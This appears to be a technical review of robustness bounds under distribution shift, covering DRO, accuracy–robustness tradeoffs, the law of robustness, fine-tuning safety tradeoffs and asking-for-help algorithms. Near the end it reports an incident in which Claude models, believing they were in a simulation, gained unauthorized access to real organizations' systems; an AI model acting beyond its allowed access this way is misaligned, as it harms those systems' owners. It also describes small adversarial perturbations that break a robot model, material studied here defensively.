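DRO reduces the distance, and robust satisficing reduces the factor that multiplies it. Each bound also has a statistical error that shrinks like n^(−1/2) and a term that no training method changes, which Li and colleagues call the environment gap. This gap is the lowest achievable risk in training minus the lowest achievable risk in deployment. It is positive if the new environment is easier, because a decision made for the old one may miss the improvement, and negative if the new environment is harder, because even the best decision does worse there.

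In the earlier example with loss |1 − xz| and all training cases at z = 1, ordinary training gives x = 1. Robust satisficing with ε = 0.1 gives x = 0.9, which lowers L from 1 to 0.9.

| Choice | Loss at z = 1 | Loss at z = 1.5 | Loss at z = 0.5 | Worst risk for a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The less sensitive choice loses 0.10 when there is no shift. It gains 0.15 if z rises to 1.5 and loses 0.05 if z falls to 0.5. It is better only for upward shifts of more than about 0.053.

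DRO does not make this exchange. The worst risk of a choice x over a ball of radius r is (1 − x) + xr, which is smallest at x = 1 whenever r is below 1. Lowering x by 0.1 raises the training loss by 0.1 and reduces the shift penalty by only 0.1r. Choosing x = 0.9 is therefore worthwhile only if the developer has reason to expect an upward shift.

Li and colleagues reach a similar general conclusion about which method suits what the developer knows about the shift. If the developer knows its size but not its direction, DRO has the better bound, because its radius can equal that size and the sensitivity term disappears. If the developer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, robust satisficing has the better bound. Its sensitivity term is smaller than DRO's when the assumed size is at most 1 − k/L of the true size (40% if k = 0.6L). If the assumed size is right or too large,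 either method can have the better bound.

Li and colleagues simulated a shop that stocks two products, with a higher cost for running out of the second. They limited the DRO ball to normal distributions because DRO over an unrestricted Wasserstein-1 ball makes the same choice as ordinary training in this problem. When the size of the shift was known, DRO generally had lower losses than robust satisficing across 500 random directions, and robust satisficing did worse than ordinary training overall. When the direction was known, the result depended on which product's demand rose. Both robust methods stock more of the second product, so they could beat ordinary training when demand for that product rose and the assumed shift was far too small. When demand rose mainly for the first product, robust satisficing got worse quickly as the assumed shift grew.

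In a second simulation, with ten stores and rising demand, overestimating the shift led DRO to order far too much when early stock was cheap, which was expensive. A robust method can therefore cost more than ordinary training even when a shift occurs.

### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether robust classifiers must be less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) constructs a problem in which robust classifiers are necessarily less accurate. Each example contains one number that indicates the correct class in, say, 95% of examples and is too large for the attacker to reverse. Each example also contains many other numbers that are only slightly related to the class.

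Suppose there are 10,000 weak numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the positive class and −0.03 in the negative class. Their average gives the right class about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every number by 0.06 can make the weak numbers of a positive case look exactly like those of a negative case, which reduces the average's accuracy to about 0.1%.

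Every other way of combining the numbers has the same conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. After the attack, a positive case with a correct reliable number looks the same as an untouched negative case with a wrong one. A classifier that labels the first correctly must mislabel the second, and the first is 19 times as common (95% against 5%). Accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19 times the ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% under attack, and one with 99.9% can have at most 1.9%. A classifier that uses only the reliable number is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

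A simpler example comes from the 2019 paper that introduced the training method TRADES. Cases lie along a line divided into short stretches of equal length, and the correct label alternates from one stretch to the next. If an attacker can move a case by the length of one stretch, a classifier that is perfect without an attack is wrong on every case under attack. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the cases, with or without an attack. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when a model's predictions change near a training case, and the developer sets the trade-off between accuracy and robustness by choosing the penalty's weight.

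Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real images are not like this, having found a clear distance between images of different classes in standard collections. If every image of class A is at least 2r from every image of class B, a smooth and perfectly accurate score exists. One such score is an input's distance to the nearest image of class B minus its distance to the nearest image of class A, divided by two. This score changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. It is at least r on every image of class A and at most −r on every image of class B, so changing any of these images by less than r cannot reverse the decision.

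Yang and colleagues conclude that networks lose accuracy in practice because the training methods either fail to make them smooth near the data or generalise poorly. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, improved generalisation.

Even if such a classifier exists, it may not be learnable from data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) includes a "No Free Robustness" theorem about a family of problems in which the last number in each input has the same sign as the label, so a linear classifier that uses it is always right. The other numbers also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule that differs from problem to problem. If the last number is small enough for an attacker to flip its sign, a robust classifier has to use the rule. With 30 other numbers, each +1 or −1, the rule assigns a label separately to each of about a billion combinations.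 A million training cases cover at most a thousandth of them, and the learner can only guess the labels of the rest.

Fitting the training data exactly can harm robustness even when the labels contain no errors. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) studied linear regression with more input variables than training cases, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. They compared the one with the smallest weights overall with ridge regression, which accepts some training error in return for smaller weights. The attacker in their analysis can change the inputs only in directions that leave the correct answer the same.

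Their formula for large problems gives the following squared errors when there are five inputs per training case and the attacker can move an input vector by 0.4:

| Method | Ordinary risk | Risk under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 8 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Always predicting zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The exact fit has the lowest ordinary risk but the highest risk under attack. Its weights are too small in the direction that matters and nonzero in directions that don't. Ordinary risk counts both errors equally, but an attacker can exploit only the second. Ridge regression reduces the second error faster than it increases the first.

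So accuracy and robustness do conflict when classes overlap or when shifts are as large as half the distance between classes. Measurements by Yang and colleagues show that the conflict is not inherent for ordinary images and very small changes, and people are both accurate and robust on most such images. In practice a gap remains: the robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the attack experiments described earlier had an ordinary accuracy of 93.7%, while Carmon and colleagues got 96.4% from ordinary training with a different network. Current explanations are imperfect training, too little data and models that are too small.

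### Why smooth fits need more parameters

The case for larger models comes mainly from the law of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider models with p parameters that fit n training cases with d inputs each. If a model fits noisy data more closely than the noise allows on average, they prove that the Lipschitz constant of its output is at least of order

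**√(nd/p),**

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how far the training error lies below the noise level. Classically, n parameters are enough to fit n cases. A smooth fit needs about d times as many. With 10,000 cases and 100 inputs, the expression equals 10 for a model with 10,000 parameters and falls to 1 only at a million.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, so even the best prediction from the inputs has a positive average squared error.
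- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. In high dimensions, this means that any smooth function is close to its average on almost every input. The probability that a function with Lipschitz constant l differs from its average by t or more is at most 2e^(−dt²/(2cl²)), for some constant c. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on spheres satisfy this when inputs have a typical length of about 1.
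- The model's output depends smoothly on its parameters, and the parameters are not enormous.

The main idea of the proof is again the union bound. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1. The question is then how likely a model is to fit them all.

1. Fix one model with Lipschitz constant l. By isoperimetry, its output cannot be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. One of these two regions has a probability of at most about e^(−d/l²).
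2. To fit the sample, the model needs a large share of the training inputs to fall in that unlikely region. The probability of this is about e^(−nd/l²).
3. Among N models, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times as large. It stays tiny unless l² is at least about nd/ln N.
4. A finite set of models can approximate a smooth class with p parameters, and ln N for that set is roughly p. This gives l ≥ √(nd/p).

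Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law is nearly the best possible. Random points in high dimensions lie far apart, so a model can place a smooth bump over each training input, whose height equals that input's label. Storing the inputs and labels takes n(d + 1) parameters, and the slope stays moderate. With fewer parameters, the model can store a projection of each input onto p/n dimensions. The projected points lie closer together, so the slope rises to about √(nd/p).

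Under the law, if a model of fixed size is trained on four times as many cases and still fits the noise as closely, its minimum Lipschitz constant doubles. A developer can avoid this by using a larger model, or by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, because the law does not apply to a model that leaves the noise unfitted. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping helped. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one does not avoid the increase, because the law still applies to the small network, up to a logarithmic factor.

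Bubeck and Sellke also made a rough comparison with experiments on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. The images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways, so they used an effective dimension of 15 to 150. From the law, they estimated that a robust network would need 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped at about 200,000 parameters and kept rising up to about 3 million. For ImageNet, they used the same reasoning to estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust networks at the time had at most about a billion. They call this discussion highly speculative because it involves guesses about the noise and the dimension.

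The proven constants are too small to give a useful number for a particular network. Peter (2026) works them out in full in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*. For a training error 0.1 below the noise level, c = 1 and as many parameters as cases, his version guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at least 1 only when each case has more than 160 million inputs. The law therefore describes scaling, and its practical value depends on the expectation that the true constants are much better.

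### Extensions of the law

In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Wu, Huang and Zhang drop the assumption of isoperimetry. For any distribution of inputs in a bounded region, the order of the minimum sensitivity then falls to √(n/p), without the factor d. They also prove a minimum of order n^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters. Some of the n inputs must lie within about n^(−1/d) of each other, and a model that fits their different noisy labels must be steep between them. With 10,000 inputs, n^(1/d) is 2.5 in ten dimensions and 1.1 in a hundred, so this limit matters mainly in low dimensions.

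Peter shows that the rate √(nd/p) still holds under weaker conditions. His results cover models with several outputs, and sequences of dependent inputs, as long as the dependence on earlier inputs fades quickly enough. They also cover inputs that concentrate less tightly around their average. This last result requires the model size to be at most a fixed multiple of the number of cases, so it does not cover models with nd parameters when d is large.

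Von Berg and colleagues extend the law to classifiers that output labels, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. They measure robustness by the average distance from a case to the nearest point that gets a different label. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest risk that any model in its class can achieve, this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)), provided that p is at least n and the decision regions are reasonably regular. The quantity p is the logarithm of the number of models in the class, which is roughly the number of parameters. With as many parameters as cases, the bound is of order 1/√d, or 0.1 for 100 inputs. To reach an average distance of order 1, the classifier again needs about nd parameters.

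Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each fitted at least 99% of its training data. Wider networks had a larger average distance to their decision boundary. This distance rose along with test accuracy, then levelled off. They explain that the best possible classifier has a certain average distance to its boundary, so increasing the distance beyond that level must reduce accuracy. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 50%, so these networks were far from the best possible.

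The law concerns the fit to the training data, but a developer cares about robustness on new data. More and colleagues connect the two. Suppose the noise in the labels has a variance of 0.04, and a model fits the training data with a root-mean-square error of 0.1. If an attacker can move each input by up to ρ and the model's output has a Lipschitz constant L with Lρ = 0.05, the average squared error under attack on the training sample is at most (0.1 + 0.05)² = 0.0225. On new data, this error cannot be below the noise variance of 0.04. A smooth model that has fitted the noise can therefore look much more robust on its training sample than it is on new data.

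More and colleagues find that, for the whole class of smooth models, the minimum Lipschitz constant is still of order n^(1/d) when the model must resist attacks. When they consider only models with a small loss under attack, the minimum also depends on how far the attacker can move an input.

These results show that a smooth fit requires a large model, but they do not show that size is enough. Peter cites work by Bombari and co-workers (2023) on two simplified kinds of network. One reached the minimum sensitivity once it had about nd parameters, but the other remained fragile at every size.

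### Capacity and learning from examples in a prompt

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, propose a more direct link between size and robustness. They study in-context learning on tasks that are linear regressions with d weights, and the shift changes the distribution of those weights. For a Wasserstein-2 radius ρ, N examples in the prompt and an attention head of dimension m, their bound is

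**worst-case risk ≤ ordinary risk + C₁ρ√(d/m) + ρ²/(2√N) + a term of order 1/N.**

If the developer can tolerate a fixed increase in risk and the first penalty dominates, the radius the model can withstand grows as √m, so quadrupling m doubles the radius.

The analysis makes the restrictive assumptions that the model has a single layer of linear attention, tasks and inputs follow normal distributions, and pretraining has found the best possible parameters. Such a model performs ridge regression on its examples. But the predictions of ridge regression do not depend on m, and neither does the paper's bound on their sensitivity. The factor √(d/m) comes from a separate assumption about how sensitivity scales with head size. Zhang, Zhang and Liu checked key derivations with the proof assistant Lean, which confirms that the steps follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe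 real models.

The second penalty does not shrink as m grows, so it also limits the result. With 100 examples and a tolerable increase of 0.1, this penalty alone caps the radius in the bound at about 1.4, however large the model is.

In synthetic tests with m from 4 to 1,024, the tolerable radius grew as m to the power 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5. The researchers then reversed the labels on some of the prompt examples given to 21 language models, which had 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, and recorded the largest share of reversed labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, that share was 0.44, 0.51 and 0.59 for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With four examples, it was slightly lower for the 7-billion-parameter model (0.57) than for the 3-billion-parameter one (0.60). A Cerebras model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 0.20, while one less than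 half its size reached 0.30.

These figures are weak evidence for the theory. Reversed labels are not a Wasserstein shift in task weights, and a model whose ordinary accuracy is near 70% fails the test almost at once, however robust it is. The highest shares are also hard to interpret, because a model that still answers correctly when 60% of the examples have the wrong label is probably relying on what it already knew about the task instead of learning from the prompt.

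### When safety requirements raise sensitivity

A safety requirement can lower one kind of sensitivity and raise another. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) study agents that receive a new task after training. In their theory, the agent controls a linear system, and a task specifies how heavily to penalize each deviation of the system. Each task has a best ordinary controller and a best safe controller, which performs as well as possible under the worst disturbances of a given total size.

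The Lipschitz constant here measures how much the best controller changes when the *task* changes. It differs from L in the three-term bound, which measures how much a trained model's loss changes when a case changes. A safe controller limits the harm from disturbances within a task, but a small change in the task may require a very different safe controller. The agent then has more to learn from the same set of training tasks.

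Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the constant for safe controllers is at least a certain factor times the constant for ordinary ones. In the simplest case, the control input and its cost both have size 1 and all the matrices line up. The factor is then 1/(6a), where a is below 1 and measures how much of the system's state carries over from one step to the next. The factor is 3.3 at a = 0.05 and 0.83 at a = 0.2, which is too small to guarantee an increase. The theorem does not apply when a is above about 0.26. The factor is largest when little carries over, partly because the ordinary controller then hardly depends on the task. In simulations with four-dimensional systems, the estimated constant was consistently higher for safe controllers, even where the theorem gave no guarantee.

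They also trained agents to imitate a safe or an ordinary teacher, then measured how much the agents' actions differed from the teacher's. The scales differ between settings, so numbers are comparable only within a setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear control | Ordinary | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Avoids banned regions | 0.6 | 145 |
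| Simulated quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Ordinary | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer-records software | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer-records software | Ordinary | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In the last setting, a Llama model with a billion parameters imitated GPT-5.2 on office tasks such as creating an account. The safe teacher also followed rules such as warning the user about an invalid email address. The two agents did about equally well on familiar tasks, but on new ones the agent that imitated the safe teacher had about 50% higher error.

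This is evidence against assuming that safe behaviour on training tasks will carry over to new tasks as well as competence does. It covers only imitation learning, and the theory uses the Lipschitz constant as a proxy for how hard it is to generalise. The experiments measure distance from the teacher's actions, not harm, so an agent that copies a safe teacher imperfectly may still do less damage than one that copies an unsafe teacher well.

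## Judging claims about capability and catastrophic risk

Slutzky and colleagues tested only a few kinds of task, so their experiments do not establish a general law that capability and safety conflict. Some writers derive such laws from robustness bounds, and others cite similar bounds as proof that a system is safe. Four checks help readers judge how far a bound supports either claim.

### Check 1: Does the theorem prove a cost?

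An upper bound of 0.179 means that the risk is at most 0.179 and may be much lower. In the driving example, the system with losses of 0.02 on clear scenes and 0.32 on foggy ones has a risk of only 0.11 after the shift to 30% fog. The bound is therefore not an estimate of the system's expected loss, and it can rise without the risk rising.

To show that capability and safety conflict, a theorem has to rule out systems that have both. For example, it could show that the ordinary error and the error under attack add up to at least some positive amount for every system in some class. The previous section's problem, with one reliable number and many weak ones, has such a limit, because accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the ordinary error rate.

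Developers often fine-tune a language model by training it further on data for a particular task, which can weaken its earlier safety training. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways to limit the damage. In one, the developer adds a penalty of λ times the model's loss on a set of safety examples. The capability gap is the difference between the model's loss on the task data and the lowest possible loss, and the safety gap is the same difference for the original safety data.

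Chen and colleagues prove that the safety gap is at most a term proportional to 1/λ, plus terms for the mismatch between the safety examples and the original safety data. Their bound on the capability gap is λ times a sum over the prompts that occur in both the safety examples and the task data. Each prompt adds its share of the safety examples multiplied by the KL divergence between the desired answers in the two datasets. If these prompts make up a tenth of the safety examples, the divergence is 2 for each of them, and λ is 0.5, then the capability gap is at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1.

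Raising λ lowers the bound on the safety gap and raises the bound on the capability gap, but these are upper bounds, so the gaps themselves need not move in opposite directions. If no prompt occurs in both datasets, the bound on the capability gap is zero for every λ, so the theorem rules out a trade-off and the developer can make the safety penalty as strong as they like without hurting task performance. The theorem holds if the model can represent the ideal answers and training finds the best solution.

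A trade-off does exist when the training data contain conflicting responses to the same prompt. Suppose the safety examples always pair a prompt with a refusal and the task data always pair it with an answer. A model that refuses with probability p has a loss of −ln p on the safety examples and −ln(1 − p) on the task data. For any model, these losses sum to at least 2 ln 2, about 1.39, so they cannot both be small for that prompt. Lowering the safety loss to 0.1 requires p = 0.905, which raises the task loss to 2.35.

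The other method keeps the model's parameters within a distance ε of their values before fine-tuning. The safety gap can then grow by at most a Lipschitz constant times ε. Like the shift penalty, this upper bound is linear in distance, here measured between parameter settings.

In experiments with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Chen and colleagues found that a lower task loss came with a higher loss on the safety data. The capability gap was smallest for programming data, whose prompts overlap little with the safety data. However, their "safety" data were Orca, a collection of general instructions for tasks such as summarising and reasoning. The results therefore show a conflict between fitting two datasets and do not measure how often the model gave harmful answers.

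**Robot models.** A vision-language-action model takes an image and an instruction and outputs a robot's movement. These models can be very fragile. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, cites a test in which changes too small for people to notice cut the success rate of one model, OpenVLA, from 95% to under 5%. Tai then proves the inequality

**capability + robustness ≤ task entropy + channel capacity.**

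All four quantities are amounts of information, measured in nats. Capability is how much the model's action reveals about what an expert would do. Robustness is how much the model's action under attack reveals about its action without an attack, minus how much the unattacked action reveals about the attacker's change. Task entropy is the uncertainty about the expert's action, and channel capacity is how much the altered image reveals about the original.

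Tai concludes that any change to a model's architecture must trade capability against robustness. The proof does not support this, because it limits the two quantities separately. Capability is at most the task entropy, since no action can reveal more about the expert's action than there is to know. Robustness is at most the channel capacity, since the two actions depend only on the two images. Adding these limits gives the theorem, which caps the sum but does not show that raising one quantity lowers the other.

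Tai's example of a policy that reaches the bound confirms this. The expert's action equals the observation, the policy copies the observation, and the disturbance is independent of it. Capability and robustness are then both at their maximum.

Real models are also far below the limit. For OpenVLA, the measured sum was between 3.58 and 10.57 nats, while the limit averaged between 2,900 and 6,000 nats, depending on the strength of the attack. A tighter version for OpenVLA's image encoder lowers the limit to between 86 and 142 nats at medium attack strength, which still leaves room for both quantities to grow several times over. Tai found no violations in 308 tests, but the inequality is proved, so these tests mainly check the estimates.

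The definition of robustness is a further problem. A robot that always stays still is unaffected by any attack, yet its robustness is zero, because a constant action reveals nothing. If an attack reverses every movement, robustness can be as high as with no attack, because the reversed movement reveals the original exactly. Tai's measurements on one set of tasks show that robustness may have little to do with success, though the success rates come from separate runs of six episodes each.

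| Largest change to a colour value | Robustness (nats) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.26 | 83% |
| 4/255 | 1.35 | 67% |
| 8/255 | 1.37 | 33% |
| 16/255 | 1.46 | 0% |

Tai also excludes shifts in the distribution of images from the theorem, so it has no bearing on the shift penalty.

### Check 2: Does a low average rule out rare disasters?

An average loss of 0.01 can mean a small error on every case or a total failure on one case in a hundred. If only a disaster has a loss of 1, the probability of disaster is at most the average loss. In the running example, the bound therefore allows disasters on up to 17.9% of cases, a rate no developer would accept for fatal crashes.

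An average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. If a thousand cars use the same system, one car may fail each day, or all of them may fail on the same day once every thousand days. The average is the same, but the second pattern could overwhelm a city's hospitals.

A developer can bound the probability of failure directly. Failure is a yes-or-no outcome and usually has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the coupling proof needs a change. The modified proof starts with a transport plan that moves cases from the training distribution P to the new distribution Q by an average distance of ρ, and with any chosen distance R.

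1. Suppose that a case fails after the move. Either it moved by at most R or it moved further.
2. If it moved by at most R, the original case lay within R of a failure.
3. The average move is ρ, so at most a share ρ/R of the cases can have moved further than R. A larger share would push the average above ρ.

Adding the two possibilities gives

**probability of failure under Q ≤ probability under P of lying within R of a failure + ρ/R.**

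The bound holds for every R. A larger R lowers ρ/R but brings more training cases within reach of a failure.

With R = 0.1, keeping ρ/R below one in a million requires a radius ρ below 10⁻⁷, two million times smaller than the 0.2 in the running example. With ρ = 0.2, R must exceed 200,000, but clear and foggy scenes are only one unit apart.

A better proof cannot remove this requirement in general. Suppose every training case lies just over 0.1 from the nearest failure. Moving one case in a million onto a failure changes the distribution by only about 10⁻⁷ in Wasserstein-1, but it makes the probability of disaster one in a million. The requirement is weaker under other measures of shift. Under Wasserstein-2, the term becomes ρ²/R², so a radius of 0.0001 is small enough. If no case can move further than 0.1, the term disappears.

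The other term also takes a lot of data to estimate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one case in a million lies within R of a failure, a developer needs about three million independent test cases, none of them that close.

In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025), Campi, Carè and colleagues prove this bound and show how to calculate it from the training data alone. They count the training cases that lie within R of a failure or touch the boundary of the fitted model. A formula then converts the count into an upper limit on the near-failure probability that holds for any training distribution. The method applies to models trained by convex optimisation, so it does not cover deep networks.

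The numerical example used 500 random points from a disk of radius 1 and the smallest convex shape containing all of them. A new point fails if it lies outside the shape. The shift radius ρ was 0.001, and the confidence level was 99.9%. Of the 30 values of R tried, the best was 0.023. At that value, ρ/R is 0.043 and the limit on the near-failure probability is about 0.165, for a total of 0.2088.

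They then built two shifts of this size. The milder one moves all points in a thin outer ring to the edge of the disk, and the harsher one moves points from just inside the fitted shape to just outside it. They also repeated the experiment with 2,000 points and a smaller shift.

| Training points | Shift radius | Bound | Failure rate, outer ring moved | Failure rate, points moved across the boundary |
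|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.2088 | 0.0719 | 0.1178 |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0662 | 0.0259 | 0.0374 |

Both bounds are less than twice the failure rate under the harsher shift, which is close for a result that holds for every training distribution. But the experiment also shows that a small shift can raise the failure rate substantially. Moving the outer ring outwards cannot lower the failure rate, so with 500 points the rate before any shift was at most 0.0719. The harsher shift therefore raised it by at least 4.6 percentage points, even though the average movement was only a thousandth of the disk's radius.

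### Check 3: Does the system change its own inputs?

The three-term bound treats cases as separate draws from a distribution. But an agent's action affects what it sees next, so a small error can lead to an unfamiliar situation later. The agent can create a distribution shift this way even if nothing else in its environment changes.

Suppose that a model predicts the next state of a system and then uses its own prediction as the next input. Let ε be the largest error it makes in one step from a correct state. Let g be the one-step constant, the most by which one step of the model can multiply the distance between two states. After each step, the total error is at most g times the previous error, plus a new error of ε. Starting from zero, the error after n steps is at most

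**ε(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹) = ε(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1),**

or nε when g = 1. If g is below 1, the total never exceeds ε/(1 − g). The table shows the bound for ε = 0.003.

| Steps | g = 0.9 | g = 1 | g = 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.061 |
| 30 | 0.029 | 0.090 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.30 | 23,000 |

In *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System*, Etienam, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that the same expression bounds the Wasserstein-2 distance between the predicted and true states. The shift radius therefore depends on how long the system runs. With g = 1.15 and ε = 0.003, the bound stays within a radius of 0.2 for 17 steps and exceeds it on the 18th.

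Etienam and colleagues trained models to predict the pressure and the amounts of oil, gas and water in an oil reservoir over 30 steps, covering 3,298 days. They estimated values of about 1.15 and 0.003 for gas. A model trained on single steps eventually explained only about 38% of the variation in gas. Another model, trained on its own predictions and penalised for violating the physical equations, stayed above 90%. Because the models differed in both respects, we can't tell from this comparison how much each change helped.

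The formula is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that errors must grow. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves lower bounds for agents that learn by copying an expert. In some problems with stable, smooth dynamics, the error of any method restricted to certain simple policies grows exponentially with the length of the task. More complex policies can avoid this growth in those problems, but if the dynamics may be unstable, there are problems where the error grows exponentially for every method. When actions are discrete tokens, as in text generation, the error grows at most polynomially.

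A developer can avoid the problem of dependent steps by treating a whole run as one case, as Herceg and Antunes did. The bound then applies again, but n counts runs instead of steps, and L must cover everything that can happen in a run. With g = 1.15, a disturbance at the start can grow 66-fold over 30 steps.

Even at a constant failure rate, the chance of at least one disaster grows over time. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster at each step has about a 63% chance of at least one disaster in a million steps.

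### Asking for help

An agent that can recognise unfamiliar situations can act alone in familiar ones and ask a supervisor about the rest, so it does not need a guarantee for every possible shift. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when this is enough to prevent catastrophe.

At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The average payoff can be high even when catastrophe is very likely. If the agent makes a mistake with a 5% chance of catastrophe on 100 of 10,000 steps, and the other steps are safe, the average payoff is 0.9995 but the product is only about 0.006.

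They assume that the agent can use what it learns from the mentor in similar situations. Under this Lipschitz condition, if the agent takes the action that the mentor would choose for another input, its probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the inputs.

A perfectly safe mentor is not enough on its own to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls to zero over time, catastrophe becomes almost certain in some problems. This is an impossibility result because it covers every possible algorithm.

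In the construction, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into many short sections. Each section has its own correct action, which can't be inferred from the others. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each mistake carries an average risk of one in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is about one in 77,000.

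The outlook is much better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The main theorem requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class with a finite VC dimension, and no small region of inputs to be too likely. A stricter limit on the class removes the condition on the inputs. The algorithm follows a policy that has matched the mentor's past answers. It asks for help at random on some steps. It also asks before taking an action if the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose that action.

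The learned policy keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance rule limits the harm from each one. For example, if L is 0.5 and the agent only acts within 0.01 of a suitable earlier input, a mistake adds at most a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. As the planned running time grows, the distance limit shrinks, and both the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps that need help approach zero.

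The algorithm needs neither L nor a shift radius, and the inputs can keep changing as long as they meet the conditions. But the bounds can shrink very slowly. With T steps and inputs of dimension m, the bound on the extra probability of catastrophe shrinks like T^(−1/(2m+1)), and the bound on the share of steps with a question like T^(−1/(4m+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. In ten dimensions, halving the first bound takes about two million times as many steps, and halving the second takes about four trillion times as many.

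The mentor also has to be safe and available in time. A driver who needs ten seconds to take over can't prevent a crash two seconds away. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions can permanently change their environment. The agent also has to earn reward, and its average shortfall per step approaches zero.

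### Check 4: Do similar inputs have similar consequences?

The shift penalty assumes that nearby cases have similar losses. But the same command may delete a test database in one setting and a hospital's records in another, and the two settings may look identical to an AI agent. If a case includes only what the agent sees, the same case can have very different losses, so the loss is not a function of the case and the coupling proof does not apply.

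To repair the proof, the developer has to include the hidden fact in the case, as with the label of the road sign whose meaning changed. The size of the shift then depends on how often the agent acts on a real system that the developer believes is simulated, and comparing the agent's inputs can't reveal how often this happens.

A case from 2026 illustrates the problem, though it does not test the theorem. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems. Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but had then been connected to the internet by mistake.

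### Using the bounds in a safety argument

The best argument for these bounds is that they make safety claims specific. An ordinary test result carries no guarantee once the data change, but a robustness bound provides one under stated conditions, each of which a regulator or another engineer can challenge. For large networks, these challenges will often succeed because L and ρ are so hard to find.

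A bound can also set an operating limit. In the running example, the risk on the training distribution is at most 0.079. If the highest acceptable average loss is 0.20, the system can tolerate a shift of up to (0.20 − 0.079)/0.5 = 0.242. The operator can monitor the incoming data and switch to a simpler system or a human driver before the shift gets that large. This works best for gradual changes that show up in the inputs and gives little protection against sudden or hidden ones.

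Bounds can also help compare designs, especially when they limit the risk from both above and below. Campi and colleagues used flight data to fit two models that predict a range for each outcome, one of them trained to withstand changes to the data. They bounded the probability that some permitted change to a case would put it outside the predicted range. This probability was between 4.8% and 12.0% for the ordinary model and between 0.2% and 2.9% for the robust one. The robust model's predicted range was 18% wider. The two intervals don't overlap, so the robust model is less vulnerable at the stated confidence level. The upper limits alone could not have ruled out that the ordinary model was safer.

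Such an argument is most likely to work for small components with known physics, such as a controller that keeps a vehicle in its lane. An engineer can calculate the controller's sensitivity, limit the disturbances it has to handle, and test complete runs. For a general-purpose AI agent, the engineer would also need a distance measure that reflects the consequences of actions in settings nobody has listed. Without one, a small Lρ is not evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely.
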